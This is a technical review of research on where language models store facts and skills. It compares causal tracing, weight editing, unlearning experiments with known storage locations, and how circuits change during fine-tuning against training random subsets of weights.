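Tracing restores the correct answer when the input is damaged, whereas the edits insert a false answer for a normal input. Hase and colleagues tried four other editing problems to check whether this mismatch explained the result. They also used three other editing methods: MEMIT, which spreads a ROME-like update over several layers, and fine-tuning of either one layer or five. The table shows the percentage of variation in the rewrite score that the layer explains, and how many percentage points tracing adds.

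| Problem | Goal of the edit | ROME: layer alone | ROME: added by tracing | Five-layer fine-tuning: layer alone | Five-layer fine-tuning: added by tracing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error injection | Insert a false answer | 94.7 | 0.1 | 77.5 | 0.2 |
| Tracing reversal | Insert the answer the model gives when the subject is noisy | 29.4 | 1.5 | 75.1 | 0.1 |
| Fact erasure | Make the true answer less likely | 85.7 | 0.0 | 69.8 | 0.2 |
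| Fact amplification | Make the true answer more likely | 88.0 | 0.0 | 42.4 | 1.1 |
| Fact forcing | Produce the true answer although the subject is noisy | 42.2 | 0.3 | 63.4 | 3.2 |

The largest gain from tracing is for fact forcing, which uses the same noisy input as tracing and has little practical use. Even there, always editing an early-to-middle layer would work better than using the tracing results to choose one. Fact erasure matters more for unlearning, but tracing added almost nothing there.

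The result also held in GPT-2 XL, on a second dataset, and when the team located facts by setting activations to zero. Tracing was no more useful for the 74 facts whose tracing effect was concentrated in a few layers than for the others. This suggests that the result doesn't arise just because most facts are stored partly in every layer.

The best layer to edit depends on what the edit should preserve. The team measured how much each edit disturbed the model's other knowledge about the subject, using descriptions of the subject that the model had written before the edit. Edits to later layers generally did less harm on this measure, but edits to earlier layers scored better on most of the others.

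### What the result refutes

Claims that a model's knowledge is localized can mean different things, and each needs its own evidence:

- **Representational localization** means that a small set of units carries information from which someone can read off the fact, for example with a classifier trained on their activations. It does not imply that the model uses that information.
- **Causal localization** means that intervening on a small set of units changes the model's behaviour on the fact in a specified way.
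- **Editable localization** means that changing weights in a limited region changes the fact without changing much else. To show that the region is special, researchers also have to try other regions with the same method and the same number of weights.

Causal tracing provides evidence of causal localization in activations, while ROME's success at layer 6 shows that the weights there are editable. Hase and colleagues show that a large tracing effect at a layer is no reason to expect that editing that layer will work better for that fact, at least for short factual prompts in two models with up to 6 billion parameters.

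This doesn't refute the tracing results. Hase and colleagues write that tracing and editing answer different questions, and that tracing shows where the activations carry the fact. They credit tracing with revealing the importance of the subject's last token, where ROME works better on average than at other tokens.

Edits succeed nearly everywhere, which also counts against uniqueness and means that a successful edit at a layer doesn't show that the layer stored the original fact. Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit at one layer can override what five or ten others contribute, so that many layers could store a fact and some happen to do so. This resembles Meng and colleagues' conjecture, but Meng and colleagues cite a finding that swapping transformer layers barely changes behaviour, while Hase and colleagues call their own hypothesis surprising because swapping layers badly damages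 a model.

The experiments provide very little evidence about exclusiveness, although Chen and colleagues cite them for it in *Navigating by Old Maps*. Hase and colleagues checked whether edits changed the answers for similar subjects, but this measures an edit's side effects, not what else the traced layer does. A whole MLP layer would almost certainly fail a test of exclusiveness, since the same few layers carry hundreds of facts. That failure would come from choosing such a large unit, and it would happen even if tracing predicted edit success perfectly.

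### Unlearning in a known location

Tracing may also have failed to predict good edits because it finds the wrong place. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, separated this possibility from the question of whether localization itself helps. They studied unlearning in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and OLMo2-7B-Instruct with TOFU, a set of 4,000 question-answer pairs about invented authors. The models had to forget a tenth of these and retain the rest.

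They first tested three existing ways of choosing weights: the Activations method from Chang and colleagues' comparison, and MemFlex and WAGLE, which use gradients on the data to forget and the data to retain. Each method ranked the rows of $W_{down}$, one row per neuron, and unlearning could change only the top 10%. For comparison, they also ran unlearning on a random 10% of rows.

Two scores summarise the trade-off between forgetting and retention, and higher is better for both. The first, the trade-off score, comes from blending the original and unlearned models in varying proportions and measuring how much each blend forgets and retains. The second, forget quality, comes from TOFU and is measured at the point where the model has lost 5% of its general usefulness.

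| Rows changed | Llama: trade-off | Llama: forget quality | OLMo: trade-off | OLMo: forget quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.529 | −14.87 | 0.582 | −14.13 |
| Activations | 0.522 | −16.84 | 0.542 | −14.44 |
| MemFlex | 0.491 | −15.97 | 0.508 | −16.53 |
| WAGLE | 0.525 | −16.61 | 0.517 | −15.17 |

Random rows did better in all 12 comparisons, though some differences are within the variation between random draws. WAGLE was designed to select individual weights, so the team also tested it that way. Two other tests used a smaller region and a different unlearning algorithm. WAGLE's trade-off score was slightly better than that of random selection in two of these three tests, but its forget quality was worse in all three.

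#### The controlled experiment

These methods might simply have chosen the wrong rows. Checking them against another attribution method would be circular because, as *LACUNA* (2026), a testbed with known storage locations, points out, it would measure only whether the two methods agree. Lee and colleagues therefore decided in advance where the model would store the knowledge:

1. They fine-tuned all of the model's weights on the authors to be retained.
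2. They picked 10% of the rows at random and trained only those on the authors to be forgotten. Everything the model learned about these authors from this training must lie in changes to those rows.
3. They unlearned the authors by changing either the same rows or a different random 10%.

If location mattered, unlearning in the true region should have been clearly better. The table gives the trade-off scores for four algorithms, averaged over five random choices of regions. Wybitul and colleagues also used two of them, WGA and RMU. NPO lowers the probability of the original answers relative to the model before unlearning, and DPO trains the model to prefer replies such as "I don't know".

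| Algorithm | Llama: true region | Llama: other region | OLMo: true region | OLMo: other region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WGA | 0.593 | 0.586 | 0.605 | 0.609 |
| NPO | 0.619 | 0.625 | 0.639 | 0.638 |
| DPO | 0.492 | 0.497 | 0.568 | 0.561 |
| RMU | 0.502 | 0.506 | 0.439 | 0.437 |

With forget quality included, the true region did better in nine of 16 comparisons and the other region in seven. The smallest p-value was 0.31. Five repetitions can't rule out a small advantage, but any advantage is small compared with the effect of changing the algorithm, which moves the Llama score from about 0.5 to about 0.6. A test with invented personal records, such as phone numbers, gave a similar result (0.482 for the true region and 0.473 for the other).

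Unlearning normally trains on the model's final output, which might be too indirect a signal to take advantage of the right location. The team therefore also trained each region to reproduce, layer by layer, the MLP outputs of the model that was never trained on the authors to be forgotten. Training the other region reproduced those outputs about as well as training the true one.

This is stronger evidence against uniqueness than the comparison with tracing, because errors in localization can't explain it. Lee and colleagues conclude that effective unlearning does not depend on changing one fixed set of parameters. The knowledge still had a definite location. When they trained the other region, the rows that had learned the facts kept their values, so the stored changes were all still in the model, and changes in the other region counteracted them. Restoring that region's earlier weights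 would bring the knowledge back in full.

The design is less informative about whether localization protects other knowledge. The team randomly chose the true region in a model that was already trained, so its rows presumably served as many other purposes as those in the other region. Changing either region would therefore probably have similar side effects. A model that stored the facts in an exclusive set of weights might behave differently. Lee and colleagues caution that their results may not carry over to models that learn with all their weights free to change.

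### A localization method that helped

An edited model can score well on the original questions and still retain the fact. In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) therefore tested edited models by rewording the questions and by retraining the models. They used Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B, with facts from CounterFact and a dataset that pairs 1,567 athletes with their sports.

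Guo and colleagues distinguish two stages in recalling a fact. Early MLPs look up the subject and add its attributes to the residual stream, and later components extract the attribute needed to answer the prompt. Causal tracing and similar methods select components by their effect on the output, so Guo and colleagues expected these methods to favour the extraction components. Editing those components might change the answer to one type of question but leave the fact available for others.

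To find the lookup layers for the athletes, they trained simple classifiers to predict each athlete's sport from the activations after each layer. Accuracy rose sharply over layers 2 to 7 in Gemma-7B and 2 to 8 in the other two models, so they selected the MLPs in those layers. For CounterFact, which has too many possible answers for such classifiers, they first found the components that affect the output directly, then the MLPs that affect it through those components.

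They fine-tuned only the selected components, with extra loss terms to preserve other facts and ordinary text prediction. The lookup, output-based and random sets had the same number of trainable weights. The table gives percent accuracy after the models were trained to forget which athletes play basketball.

| Components trained | Basketball players, original prompt | Basketball players, multiple choice | Other athletes | MMLU |
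|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact lookup | 0.2 | 11.0 | 99.5 | 61.3 |
| Causal tracing | 20.1 | 84.9 | 99.8 | 61.1 |
| Attribution patching | 0.0 | 76.7 | 100.0 | 60.2 |
| Random components | 95.2 | 82.2 | 98.0 | 61.2 |
| All MLPs | 0.0 | 27.9 | 99.4 | 60.6 |
| Whole model | 0.0 | 19.6 | 98.5 | 59.5 |

The problem is clearest with attribution patching, a gradient-based estimate of the effect of patching. Editing the components this method selected stopped the model from giving the right answer to the original prompt, but the model still chose that answer 76.7% of the time in multiple choice. Editing the lookup layers stopped it from giving the right answer in either format.

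The lookup layers' advantage over training the whole model is much smaller. Guessing among the four sports would give 25% accuracy, and training the whole model already brought accuracy below that. The right answer was "basketball" every time, so a model could score well by avoiding one word. A better test assigned new sports to individual athletes. Editing the lookup layers made models choose the new sport in multiple choice more often than any other method did, by more than 40%.

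#### Retraining and remaining traces

The team then retrained the edited models on the correct sports for half of the edited athletes and tested them on the other half. If an edit has only hidden the facts, retraining on some of them may bring back the rest. Models edited at the components chosen by causal tracing recovered as much as 63% of the forgotten information, compared with about 20% for models edited at the lookup layers. But editing the whole model, all MLPs or random components did about as well on this test as editing the lookup layers. The result is therefore mainly evidence against choosing components by their effect on the output. On CounterFact, models recovered no more than 7% with any method.

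After output-based edits, classifiers trained on early-layer activations could still identify the original sport almost perfectly. The comparison partly guarantees this result, since an edit to a late layer cannot change the activations before it. Still, the result supports the idea that such edits override a fact that remains present in earlier layers.

The lookup layers are also a large set. For 16 CounterFact facts, they contained about 1.13 billion weights, 36% of which were also in the set chosen by causal tracing. When the team instead zeroed selected weights within each set, using masks of equal size, the lookup layers still gave the best multiple-choice results. The random components in the table are a weak control because they were trained with learning rates tuned for causal tracing, which may be why they failed even on the original prompt.

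### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from how the studies define success. Guo and colleagues also found that their editing methods performed about equally on the original prompts. Editing the lookup layers gave better results mostly on questions in a new format and after retraining, which neither Hase and colleagues nor Lee and colleagues tested. An edit that overrides a fact would do well in both of those studies but could still fail Guo and colleagues' tests.

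The two studies also compared different kinds of regions. Lee and colleagues drew both of theirs at random from the whole model, so each included early and late layers, while Guo and colleagues compared sets that differed in depth. The advantage Guo and colleagues found may therefore come from editing layers that act before the model retrieves the fact, and may not require identifying the weights that store it. That would fit Lee and colleagues' finding that the choice of rows hardly matters when the mix of depths is the same.

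Classifiers identified the lookup layers, which is representational evidence, and edits to those layers were robust. This link between representational and editable localization is an experimental finding about particular facts in three models, so it can't justify choosing an editing site from a classifier alone. Applying the multiple-choice and retraining tests to Lee and colleagues' models would help settle the disagreement. If edits to the true region withstood retraining better than edits to the other region, the true region's location would matter for removing knowledge, even though it makes no difference to the scores Lee and colleagues measured.

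## What happens to a located set during fine-tuning

Every search described so far examines a model at a single moment. But someone who plans to fine-tune only the located set needs it to contain the components the model will use after training, and training may change which components those are.

A set can also be complete for training, meaning that it contains every component that matters for the skill after unrestricted training. A search before training can only find the components that matter in the original model. Suppose a skill depends on components $B_1$ and $B_2$, and unrestricted training would shift it to $A_1$ and $A_2$. The set $\{B_1, B_2\}$ is complete for the original model, but training only that set keeps $A_1$ and $A_2$ frozen.

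This matters less if training can build the skill elsewhere, because a model may then learn well from a set that is incomplete in this sense.

### Tracking circuits through training

*Navigating by Old Maps* is the most direct study of the problem. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-7B and LLaMA3-8B on a target task while trying to preserve another ability, by minimising

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_t)\in D_t}[\mathcal{L}(y_t \mid x;\theta')] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D_p}[\mathcal{L}(y \mid x;\theta')]$$

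$\mathcal{L}$ is the prediction error, $D_t$ holds examples of the target task, and $D_p$ holds examples of the ability to preserve. They set $\lambda$ to 1, so both terms count equally. The five main target tasks were arithmetic, Boolean logic, sentiment (SST-2), gendered pronouns and WinoGrande. The task to preserve was OpenBookQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions. They trained for ten passes through the data and searched for the target task's circuit at 20 points in each pass. They describe the results with three measures.

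**Circuit distance** is how far the effects of the connections have moved since training began:

$$CD = \sum_{i,j} |I_{ij}(\theta') - I_{ij}(\theta)|$$

$I_{ij}$ is the effect of swapping in another input's activation along the connection from component $i$ to component $j$. The team divides by the largest observed range of effects so that tasks with larger output scores don't get larger distances.

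**Circuit stability** is how consistently the search ranks connections when it uses different examples. The team draws two random subsets $s$ and $s'$, each with 20% of the target data, finds a circuit from each, and computes the rank correlation $\rho$ between the two lists of effects:

$$CS(\theta') = \mathbb{E}_{s,s'}\left[\rho(C_s^{\theta'}, C_{s'}^{\theta'})\right]$$

A value of 1 means both subsets give the same ranking. Chen and colleagues interpret a low value as a sign that the model does not yet have a stable mechanism.

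**Circuit conflict** is meant to show how much two tasks compete for the same components. Counting shared components would overstate the competition, because a task that can use either $B$ or its substitute $B'$ need not compete for $B$. The team therefore translates each circuit into logical clauses, using the AND and OR labels from their earlier work, and has a solver look for clauses that can't all be true together:

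$$CC(\theta) = \min \mathrm{UNSAT}(\Phi_t^{\theta} \wedge \Phi_p^{\theta})$$

$\Phi_t$ and $\Phi_p$ are the clauses for the two tasks, and the score is the number of clauses in the smallest contradictory group. If the score was computed exactly as defined, it need not rise with the number of conflicts. Two circuits that conflict on a hundred separate components could still score 2, if the smallest contradictory group contains two clauses.

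### Attention and MLP components

When fine-tuning could change every weight, the circuits moved in all five tasks. Chen and colleagues report that attention components moved more than MLP components and had lower stability. They link this to the common view that attention carries skills, such as copying a pattern, while MLPs store facts. To test this link, they trained Mistral-7B on two skill tasks (induction and reversing a list) and two sets of factual statements (FEVER and zsRE).

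| Task | Attention components in the circuit | MLP components in the circuit | Attention distance | MLP distance | Attention stability | MLP stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Induction | 75% | 6% | 1.65 | 0.84 | 0.66 | 0.85 |
| Reverse | 64% | 9% | 1.54 | 0.74 | 0.59 | 0.76 |
| FEVER | 34% | 41% | 1.15 | 0.46 | 0.88 | 0.95 |
| zsRE | 37% | 56% | 1.20 | 0.41 | 0.86 | 0.94 |

Attention moved more than the MLPs in all four tasks, and both moved more in the skill tasks than in the factual ones. The team says that skill tasks leave MLP distance nearly unchanged, but the MLP distances for induction and list reversal are almost twice those for the factual tasks. In a separate experiment on gendered pronouns, the MLPs moved more than attention, with distances of 0.95 and 0.89.

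Part of the difference may come from the number of components. This scheme counts four matrices for each attention head, with dozens of heads per layer, but only two for each layer's MLP. Mistral has 32 layers, so about 64 of its roughly 4,000 components belong to MLPs. The distance is defined as a sum over connections, without dividing by their number. If the team computed it that way, attention would tend to score higher even if the average connection of each kind changed equally.

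#### Real change and measurement noise

Circuit distance also counts errors in estimating the effects. Suppose a connection has a true effect of 0.10 before and after training, but the search estimates it as 0.13 the first time and 0.06 the second. The connection adds 0.07 to the distance although its true effect hasn't changed. Errors in other connections can't cancel this, because the formula adds absolute values.

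Researchers could measure this noise by finding two circuits in the same model and computing the distance between them. Chen and colleagues instead compare the initial circuit with itself, so their starting distance is zero. They had already found in their 2025 paper that circuits for the same task in the same model differ between random seeds.

The stability scores suggest that the noise is substantial. During training on induction alone, stability fell from 0.63 to 0.23 after one pass through the data and to 0.16 after two, when two samples from the same dataset gave nearly unrelated rankings. The distance had already reached 1.25 after the first pass, close to its final value of 1.35. Accuracy fell from 45% to 5%, stayed at zero for three passes, and then recovered to 88%. The early distances therefore compare the original circuit with the circuit of a model that fails the task almost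 every time.

Lower stability would also make attention seem to move more than MLPs, since noisier estimates produce larger distances. Noise probably isn't the whole explanation, because stability had risen to 0.89 by the end of training and the distance was still large.

Chen and colleagues also trained the model on 500 examples per task that it already answered correctly. Attention distances were still 0.80 to 1.06, and accuracy dropped by 3 to 7 points. They conclude that circuits change even when the model has mastered the skill. The drop in accuracy shows that the model changed, but noise alone may account for some of the distance. The highest attention distance in that series of experiments was 1.89, for syntactic agreement.

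### Located components against random ones

The central experiment compares three ways of fine-tuning Mistral-7B on the five target tasks:

- **Free:** all weights can change.
- **Located:** the team finds the 800 most important components before training and freezes the rest.
- **Random:** the team picks 800 components at random, with the same split between attention and MLPs, and freezes the rest.

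Training only the located components gave higher accuracy than unrestricted training on both the target task and the preserved one, with less circuit conflict. But training random components worked about as well. Chen and colleagues conclude that restricting training helps, and that knowing the circuit adds nothing. They suggest that training fewer weights makes the problem easier.

They argue that the failure occurs because the circuit before training contains only a fraction of the components that training would use, and freezing the rest obstructs the model's normal development. As evidence, they point out that circuit distance was larger in both restricted runs than in free training.

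That evidence is ambiguous because a connection's effect depends on activations, so it can change even if the weights at both ends are frozen. A component can therefore become important during training even if its own weights don't change, as Sun and colleagues' weight-patching experiments suggested for attention heads. Predicting the final circuit perfectly might not be enough to identify the weights that need to change.

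#### Larger circuits

If the located set fails because it leaves out future components, enlarging it should help. Chen and colleagues varied the set's size from 500 to 4,000 components for arithmetic and report that located sets start to outperform random ones at about 3,000 to 3,500. They acknowledge that that many components make up nearly 80% of the network, and that training them all comes close to ordinary fine-tuning.

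The experiment can't show much at that size, because two sets that each cover 80% of the components must share at least three quarters of their members. The differences in accuracy were also tiny. Across all nine sizes, target accuracy ranged from 0.71 to 0.76 for located sets and from 0.72 to 0.75 for random ones. The team repeated their training experiments with five random seeds and describes the variation as narrow, but gives no error bars for the comparison of sizes.

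Accuracy on the preserved task is even less informative. It stayed between 0.24 and 0.27 for both kinds of set. OpenBookQA questions have four options, so guessing gives 0.25. Neither kind of set preserved a measurable ability to answer these questions, so these results can't be used to tell which kind protects other skills better.

The reports of target accuracy also conflict. The main text states that arithmetic accuracy never rose above its level before training, but the appendix lists arithmetic among the tasks that started below 40% accuracy and reports a gain of 33 points.

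### The "illusion of effectiveness"

Other researchers have reported that located sets do much better than random ones, especially in unlearning and fact editing. Chen and colleagues argue that these applications mostly involve facts, which depend on MLPs. MLP circuits change little during fine-tuning, so the circuit before training happens to remain a good guide, which creates what they call an illusion of effectiveness.

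To test this, they had Mistral-7B unlearn either WMDP-Bio, a set of biology questions, or the induction skill, while preserving its accuracy on OpenBookQA. They measured forgetting as one minus accuracy on the unlearned task, and retention as accuracy on OpenBookQA.

| Task | Components trained | Forgetting | Retention | Attention distance | MLP distance | Conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
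| Biology | All | 0.685 | 0.467 | 0.84 | 0.57 | 1055 |
| Biology | Random | 0.716 | 0.441 | 1.12 | 0.96 | 1242 |
| Biology | Located | 0.736 | 0.457 | 1.05 | 0.74 | 1091 |
| Induction | All | 0.873 | 0.324 | 1.25 | 0.89 | 1233 |
| Induction | Random | 0.952 | 0.359 | 1.59 | 1.05 | 1153 |
| Induction | Located | 0.955 | 0.367 | 1.56 | 1.11 | 1129 |

As predicted, the located set beats the random set by more on biology than on induction. The margins on biology are 0.020 in forgetting and 0.016 in retention, compared with 0.003 and 0.008 on induction. The MLP distance with located components is also smaller for biology.

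But these numbers are weak support for the claim, because neither task left much room for a difference between located and random sets. A forgetting score of 0.736 means the model still answered 26.4% of the biology questions correctly, compared with 28.4% for the random set. The questions have four options, so both models scored close to chance. With 1,000 test questions, sampling alone would give each score a standard error of about 1.4 points. On induction, the random set already reached 0.952, so a better choice of components could have added less than 0.05.

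Unrestricted training also preserved OpenBookQA performance best in the biology experiment, so locating components did not provide the protection that is supposed to justify locating them. A two-point gap doesn't reproduce the large advantage the team set out to explain.

The word "illusion" is also misleading for factual tasks. If MLP circuits barely move, a set located before training is a useful guide for those tasks, a point conceded in the appendix. The same cannot be assumed for skills carried by attention.

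The results may not generalise from one unlearning method to another. *Storage Is Not Strategy* (2026) reports that the best way to choose parameters for unlearning depends on the training objective and the kind of information to be removed.

### Locating components after training

If the circuit located before fine-tuning is a poor guide to which components to train, the one located afterward should be better. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned the whole model on arithmetic, located the circuit in the fine-tuned model, then returned to the original weights and trained only the components in that circuit. They report a substantial advantage on both the target task and the task they wanted to preserve.

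This "future" localization requires a finished training run before the restricted run can start, so it doesn't save any work. It helps test the explanation because it shows that some choices of components can beat the one made before training. It doesn't show why they do better, since components chosen this way carry information about where a successful run ended up.

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) had independently obtained a similar result in *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*. They fine-tuned models with 1.4 to 6.7 billion parameters on mathematical tasks that the models initially did badly. They compared the circuits before and after training and picked the five layers whose connections had changed most. Then they restarted fine-tuning from the original models with LoRA, using larger adapters in those layers or, for comparison, in five random layers.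 The scores are percent accuracy, averaged over five seeds.

| Task | Layers chosen from the circuits | Random layers |
|---|---|---|
| Addition and subtraction | 82.7 | 77.5 |
| Multiplication and division | 96.0 | 95.5 |
| Number sequences | 92.2 | 81.7 |
| Least common multiple | 92.6 | 90.4 |
| Linear functions | 99.4 | 97.7 |

Both sets of layers had the same number of trainable weights, so location made a difference here. But the team didn't test layers chosen from the initial circuit alone, so the experiment can't show whether that circuit is worse than a newer one.

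They came closer to a forecast on one task, two-step calculations such as (61 − 45) × 45, where they combined the circuits for the two separate operations instead of using the circuit for the whole calculation. The layers chosen this way gave 65.5% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for layers chosen from the whole calculation's circuits and 62.3% for random layers.

#### Forecasting the final circuit

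In *Beyond Static Interpretability* (Chen, Zhu and Wang, 2026), three members of the original team try to predict the final circuit. They first fine-tune the model very slightly, using 1% of the data and 1% of the normal learning rate. This gives a small change in the weights, $\Delta\theta$, which they treat as the direction of training and extend by a factor $K$. If $E_\theta(a)$ is the estimated effect of component $a$, the forecast is

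$$E_{\theta'}(a) \approx E_\theta(a) + \tfrac{1}{2}\left[S(\theta) + S(\theta + K\Delta\theta)\right]\cdot K\Delta\theta$$

where $S$ is the gradient of the effect with respect to the weights. In other words, the method measures how fast the component's importance is growing at both ends of the extended path, averages the two rates and multiplies by the distance. With invented numbers, suppose a component has an effect of 0.02, and one step of size $\Delta\theta$ raises it by 0.001 at the start and 0.003 at the end. If $K$ is 50, the forecast is $0.02 + 0.002 \times 50 = 0.12$. For even the highest-ranked components, the original effect was at least ten times smaller than the added term, so the ranking depends very little on the circuit as it stood.

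The team tested the forecast on Mistral-7B by training the top 20% of individual weights and, separately, by giving larger LoRA adapters to more important matrices. The table gives percent accuracy.

| Basis for the choice | Boolean logic, top 20% of weights | Arithmetic, top 20% of weights | Arithmetic, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 69.3 | 15.7 | 71.8 |
| Random | 88.3 | 43.8 | 76.4 |
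| Model before training | 87.5 | 55.8 | 83.5 |
| Model after the short run | 92.8 | 87.2 | 99.6 |
| Forecast of the final model | 98.5 | 98.8 | 100.0 |

The forecast did best, but the second and third rows also qualify the earlier paper's findings. On arithmetic, weights chosen before training beat random ones by 12 points, and matrices chosen for LoRA beat random ones by 7. On Boolean logic and a group of language-understanding tasks, the circuit found before training and the random choice scored within one point of each other. The two experiments differ, since the arithmetic questions here were multiple choice and the training had no second task to preserve. Still, these results don't support a general rule that a circuit found before training is useless for skills.

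The baseline without selection, which fine-tunes every weight, is suspiciously weak. It scored only 15.7% on the arithmetic questions, where guessing among the seven options gives about 14%. A learning rate that suits a restricted set may not suit the whole model.

It is also unclear whether the forecast works because it finds the future circuit. On four other tasks, 18% to 26% of the 50 most important units before training were still among the top 50 after full fine-tuning. The forecast raised this overlap to between 28% and 36%, so it still missed about two thirds of the final top 50. Units chosen after the short run matched the final circuit no better than those chosen before it, although they gave far higher accuracy on arithmetic. Two complete training runs might also end with different top 50s, and comparing them would show how much overlap to expect.

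The method also depends partly on the finished run, because the team chose the range of $K$ by comparing forecasts with a fully fine-tuned model. They found that tasks with low initial accuracy need a larger $K$, which could guide the choice for a new task. The exact value had little effect on accuracy, which was at least 98.8% on Boolean logic for every way of setting $K$ they compared.

### How general the shift is

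No independent team seems to have repeated the comparison of 800 located and 800 random components, but some studies bear on whether important components change during training.

*Parameter Importance is Not Static* (Lin, Xue and colleagues, 2026) argues that the set of important weights changes during fine-tuning. Its method reverses locate-then-update by freezing the most important 1% of weights, to protect what the model has learned, and training the rest. Importance is a running average of each weight's squared gradient. On LLaMA-3-8B, training on a series of tasks gave an average score of at most 7.48 out of 10 without freezing, 7.68 with a fixed frozen set and 7.98 with a frozen set chosen again every 500 steps. The order was the same in three other models.

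This supports updating the set, but the tasks arrived in stages, so the weights that matter could change because the data changed. The reported comparisons also don't include a frozen set of random weights.

Wang and colleagues found a more limited change. The components in their circuits mostly stayed the same, while the connections changed at two to three times the rate of the components. Locate-then-update ignores the connections, so the trainable set can stay current even when training rewires the circuit extensively.

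Attention circuits for skills do not always move during fine-tuning, and on tasks that a model already does well, even the connections may change little. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (2024) located a circuit of attention heads in Llama-7B that tracks which object is in which box, and tested the same circuit without adjustment in three fine-tuned versions of the model. Wang and colleagues summarise this line of research as showing that fine-tuning mainly strengthens the existing circuit and adds a few components. Internal features do not all respond in the same way. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) found that the direction in activations that represents truthfulness survives further training, but the one for refusing requests changes.

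### Training random subsets

Research on sparse fine-tuning suggests that a model can often learn a skill well when only a random set of its components is trained, contrary to what the comparison with random components assumes.

Adewuyi, Okibe and Ivanov (2026), in *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis*, used reinforcement learning to train small Qwen2.5 models on mathematics problems and a sorting task, rewarding correct answers. They trained a random 1% of the weights in each matrix and froze the rest. Nearly all of the 20 random sets they tried matched or beat training every weight, although any two sets had almost no weights in common. Performance held up down to about 0.05% of the weights and fell sharply at 0.01%. Training random weights throughout the network also worked better than training the same number in only the first or last layer.

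Their explanation is that each training step may change the model's predictions only slightly, and that only a few directions of change in the weights affect those predictions much. They estimate about 44 such directions for a model with 490 million weights. A random 1% of the weights is still 4.9 million, more than enough to move the model along 44 directions as long as no single weight dominates any of them.

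Adewuyi and colleagues also had to change the learning rate, using $10^{-6}$ for the full model and $10^{-4}$ for the random 1%. *Navigating by Old Maps* uses $10^{-5}$ throughout, so some of the advantage of restricted over free training may come from the learning rate rather than the smaller number of weights.

Random sets have also worked in supervised fine-tuning, though reinforcement learning may be unusually tolerant of them because its updates are small. Adewuyi and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which training a random 0.001% of the weights was enough for language tasks, and a 2021 study in which random sets failed on vision tasks. *SliceFine* (2025) reports strong results on GLUE from training a random 10% of each matrix in RoBERTa, but it draws new weights at intervals, so more than 10% change over the whole run.

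This is consistent with Panigrahi and colleagues' finding that random masks recovered very little of a fine-tuned skill. They trained all the weights first and then kept a random part of the result, which discarded most of what training had built. If the random set is fixed *before* training, the model can build the whole change inside it. A finished skill can therefore have a definite location even though training could have put it almost anywhere.

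Located and random components may perform equally well because both sets are large enough to learn the task. In that case, even a located set that contained every component of the final circuit might perform no better than a random one. Equal performance therefore doesn't prove that the located set left out something essential.

The choice of which parameters to train can matter even when a random choice works. *Random Initialization of Gated Sparse Adapters* (2025) tests RoSA, which combines LoRA with a sparse set of trainable weights. RoSA beat LoRA on mathematical reasoning when those weights were chosen at random, and did better still when they were chosen using a completed fine-tuning run. *LOFIT* trains far fewer parameters, adding one learned vector at each of 3% to 10% of the attention heads, and choosing the heads for the specific task can improve its results.

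The choice of components probably matters most when few are trained. Repeating the 800-component experiment with smaller and smaller sets, with the learning rate tuned separately for each size, would test whether located sets still work at sizes where random sets fail. The smallest sets that Chen and colleagues tried had 500 components, about an eighth of the network.

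## Tests on models whose storage location is known

Without known storage locations, researchers can only check one localization method against another. Agreement between two methods is weak evidence that either is correct. They might select the same 90 out of 100 neurons because those neurons store the fact, or because both methods are biased toward neurons with large activations. If the methods disagree, the comparison can't show which one is right.

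Researchers can avoid this circularity by choosing the location before the model learns the material. Chang and colleagues did this with single sentences, and Lee and colleagues did it with material about invented authors. *LACUNA* chooses the location at the level of individual weights and uses the result to grade unlearning methods.

### Writing personal data into chosen weights

The team started from two open models, OLMo-2 with 1 billion parameters and OLMo-3 with 7 billion. The material to learn came from profiles of 1,200 invented people, with details such as e-mail addresses, phone numbers, birth cities and driver's licence numbers. The team split the people into six groups and assigned each group a random 5% of the eligible weights, with no overlap. (The embeddings, the normalisation layers and the last two transformer blocks were not eligible.) Then they continued the models' pre-training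 on a mixture of texts:

1. For text about one of the people, they computed the gradient for every weight and set it to zero outside the group's 5%, so only those weights could learn from it.
2. For ordinary text, they updated all the weights.

The people to forget come from three groups, and the people to retain come from three others. The data to forget and the data to retain are therefore stored in separate regions, each with 15% of the eligible weights.

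With only 1% or 2% of the weights per group, neither model memorised enough to be useful, and even with 5% they memorised less than models that could use all their weights. Adewuyi and colleagues found that a random 1% was enough for reinforcement learning on mathematics, so storing many new facts may take more weights than adjusting a skill. The chosen weights also don't stand out, since a classifier built to detect signs of the masked training did little better than guessing, with an F1 score of 0.485 against 0.438.

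### Scoring the weights a method changes

To grade a method, the team gives every weight a score, such as how far unlearning moved it. For any threshold, the weights that score above it form a located set. The true-positive rate is the share of the forget region's weights that are in this set, and the false-positive rate is the share of all other weights that are in it. The ROC curve plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate as the threshold falls, and the area under the curve (AUC) summarises the curve in one number.

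Suppose a model has seven weights, of which A and B store the data. Unlearning moves A by 0.9, P by 0.7, Q by 0.6, B by 0.4 and the other three by 0.2 or less. (These numbers are invented.)

| Threshold | Located set | True-positive rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | A | 50% | 0% |
| 0.5 | A, P, Q | 50% | 40% |
| 0.3 | A, P, Q, B | 100% | 40% |
| 0 | all seven | 100% | 100% |

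The curve has a height of 0.5 up to a false-positive rate of 40% and a height of 1 above that, so the area under it (AUC) is 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 1 = 0.8. This is also the probability that a random weight from inside the region scores higher than a random weight from outside it. Weight A scores higher than all five outside weights and weight B scores higher than three, so the inside weight has the higher score in eight of the ten pairs. A perfect ranking has an AUC of 1, and a random one has 0.5.

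The true-positive rate measures completeness only for storage, since a set that contains the whole region still lacks the weights that process the question and produce the answer. The false-positive rate is relevant to exclusiveness because weights outside the region learned nothing from the data and presumably serve other purposes. But a rate of zero would not establish exclusiveness, because the weights inside the region were also trained on ordinary text.

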